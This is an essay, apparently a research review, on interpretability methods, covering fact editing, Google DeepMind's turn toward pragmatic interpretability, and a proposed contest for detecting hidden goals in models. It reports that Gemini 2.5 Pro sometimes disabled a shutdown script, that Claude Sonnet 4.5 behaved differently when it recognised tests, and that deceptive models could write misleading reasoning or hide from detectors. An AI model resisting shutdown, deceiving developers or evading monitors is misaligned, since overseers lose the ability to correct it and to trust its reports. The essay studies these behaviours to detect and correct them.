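"Does Localization Inform Editing?" suggests that many layers could store any given fact, and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. The paper acknowledges that this is puzzling, because swapping a model's layers badly damages it. It concludes that tracing shows where information passes through the network, which is a different question from where best to intervene when editing.

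This finding undermines a common way of checking interpretability claims, in which researchers edit the part of the model they identified and treat the change in behavior as confirmation. The change confirms little if editing elsewhere works just as well. The finding is weaker evidence against circuits, because causal tracing finds a location without explaining the computation there, and a fuller account might still predict which edits work. Hase and colleagues tested only short factual sentences in fairly small models, and they think interpretability will probably help with editing eventually.

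### The circuit-style team changes its aim

Nanda's confidence in full reverse engineering had faded by July 2025, when he spoke to Wiblin for 80,000 Hours. In his introduction, Wiblin suggests that recognizing 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people "muddle through" if they also use other techniques.

In December 2025 the team made the change official in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and now chose problems it thought mattered for making AGI go well. Each project needs a long-term goal and a proxy task to measure progress toward it. The team tries simple methods first and usually gives an exploratory idea about two weeks to show promise.

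It gave several reasons for the change:

- Sparse autoencoders still leave substantial errors when they reconstruct activations, and the errors show no sign of going away.
- Networks often repair themselves when researchers disable a part, which muddies the results of experiments. The Chinchilla team had suspected something similar.
- Newer models write long chains of reasoning, use tools and act over many steps, so there is far more to trace than a single answer.
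- Models designed to be easy to interpret are still too expensive to build at the size of the leading systems.
- Current models show behavior worth studying directly, such as recognizing tests. Researchers can also train models to have hidden goals, which gives them a known answer to check against.

The team suspects that networks contain some clear structure and a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and that interpretability research has mostly explained the structure. This matches the Chinchilla study, where "second item in a list" was clear but whatever was specific to the letters A, B, C and D was not.

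Its main example is again Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behavior in Anthropic's tests rose from 0% to about 8% after researchers subtracted the direction for recognizing tests. They found this direction using a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The team notes that the direction might also represent ideas about misbehavior and so have caused some of it, but doubts this.

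In another example, researchers gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of math problems and told it that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that it seemed confused about which instruction took priority. When the prompt clearly said that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

That investigation did not require tracing circuits, and changing the prompt gave an independent check on the explanation. The same approach is less reassuring for catching deception, because a model deceiving its developers could write misleading reasoning and then comply whenever it detected a likely test.

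### The defense of ambitious work

The announcement prompted objections within days. One commenter argued that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. The team accepted that some researchers should work this way and said its members disagreed about how many. It thinks most of the field already favors curiosity-driven work, so one more researcher would probably do more good on a practical problem.

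*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* replies that full reverse engineering also has ways to measure progress. For example, researchers can switch off everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the model still performs the task. The OpenAI researcher who wrote it admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests devised so far, so the field has to use weaker ones. These scores show that full reverse engineering is still far off.

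The post's best evidence is a comparison with the circuit in GPT-2, which included more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in all. OpenAI's newer circuits explain behavior of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and units. They also pass a somewhat stricter test, in which the researchers replace everything outside the circuit with its average over general text rather than over examples of the task.

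The comparison favors the newer work because OpenAI trained those models from scratch to have few connections, while GPT-2 was an ordinary model. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls the project "a very ambitious bet" and says there is a long way to go before it explains the most powerful models. The post's author predicts that the methods could probably extend to existing models.

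A commenter on the post doubted that the goal makes sense. The commenter argued that no person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere else in the model. The commenter saw little reason to call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic if researchers settle for a good but uncertain argument.

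Another commenter gave a better reason to keep trying. A model trained to avoid setting off a detector may learn to hide the signal instead of dropping the behavior. An explanation of why the behavior arises might be harder to evade and might let developers fix the cause. This is plausible, but nobody has yet shown it in a model that was hiding the signal.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, argues that a measurable task tends to displace the goal of understanding the model. It cites natural language autoencoders, whose descriptions of activations can be false and can't be traced to any particular part of an activation. It recommends committing either to understanding the model or to improving the measurement.

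Researchers don't always have to choose between understanding a model and working on proxy tasks, because a proxy task can test understanding. Nanda's team had claimed that a single direction in activation space controls whether a model refuses a request. If so, removing the direction should stop the model from refusing, which researchers can check. A task that only rewards detection is a riskier test of understanding. The team's example is a lie detector that responds to phrases like "I should lie now" and misses a model that lies without admitting it.

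### Questioning a model that may be lying

The two groups at Google DeepMind are now closer in approach than their starting points suggest. Nanda's team describes complete reverse engineering as one bet among several and thanks Kim, among others, for making the same points earlier. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists the team's new approach and agentic interpretability under the same heading. Nanda's team also uses methods that don't look inside a model, such as reading the model's written reasoning.

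The groups had agreed on much of this earlier in 2025, in their joint paper on agentic interpretability. Kim and colleagues conceded in that paper that inspective methods may be better for high-stakes audits and that conversation is probably an inefficient way to get a complete explanation. They recommend developing conversational methods now, while most models still cooperate.

They still think conversation can help against deception. During their "open-model surgery", a deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with what researchers find by changing its activations, like a suspect whose claims the police can check against physical evidence. A long conversation could also produce contradictions without surgery.

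The method's weakness is that honest models also explain themselves badly. If a model's explanation differs from what an experiment shows it relied on, the explanation may be a lie or an honest mistake. For comparison, researchers would need to measure how often the explanations of models known to be honest fail in the same way.

The remaining difference is mostly in purpose. Some research aims to help people learn from machines and some aims to make AI safer, but neither aim requires tracing all of a model's circuits.

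### A contest between methods

An experiment could test whether tracing circuits catches deception that other methods miss. In an earlier exercise, teams tried to discover a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model. Nanda's team praises the exercise but points out that the investigators also received training data containing obviously suspicious documents, so some could succeed by searching the text.

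A harder version would withhold the training data. It would include perhaps 20 models, half with hidden goals and half without, and no investigator would know which were which. Three teams would have equal time. One could only talk to the models, another could also use probes, steering and sparse autoencoders, and a third could trace circuits as well. The organizers would count the hidden goals each team found and the models it wrongly identified as having one, and would ask each team to predict what the models would do in new situations.

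Some of the models should have been trained against probes, to test whether circuits are harder to evade. If the third team caught models that the others missed, that would be strong evidence for tracing mechanisms. If the others did equally well, the extra work would be hard to justify for this purpose.

The fact-editing result suggests a second, smaller test. Researchers could trace the circuit for a fact, use it to predict which edits will change the model's answer without affecting related facts, and check whether those predictions are more accurate than those of a simple rule such as "always edit layer 6".

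The main limit of the deception experiment is that researchers would have trained the models to deceive. A model that came to deceive on its own might do it differently, so success would show only that a method works on the kinds of deception researchers know how to create.
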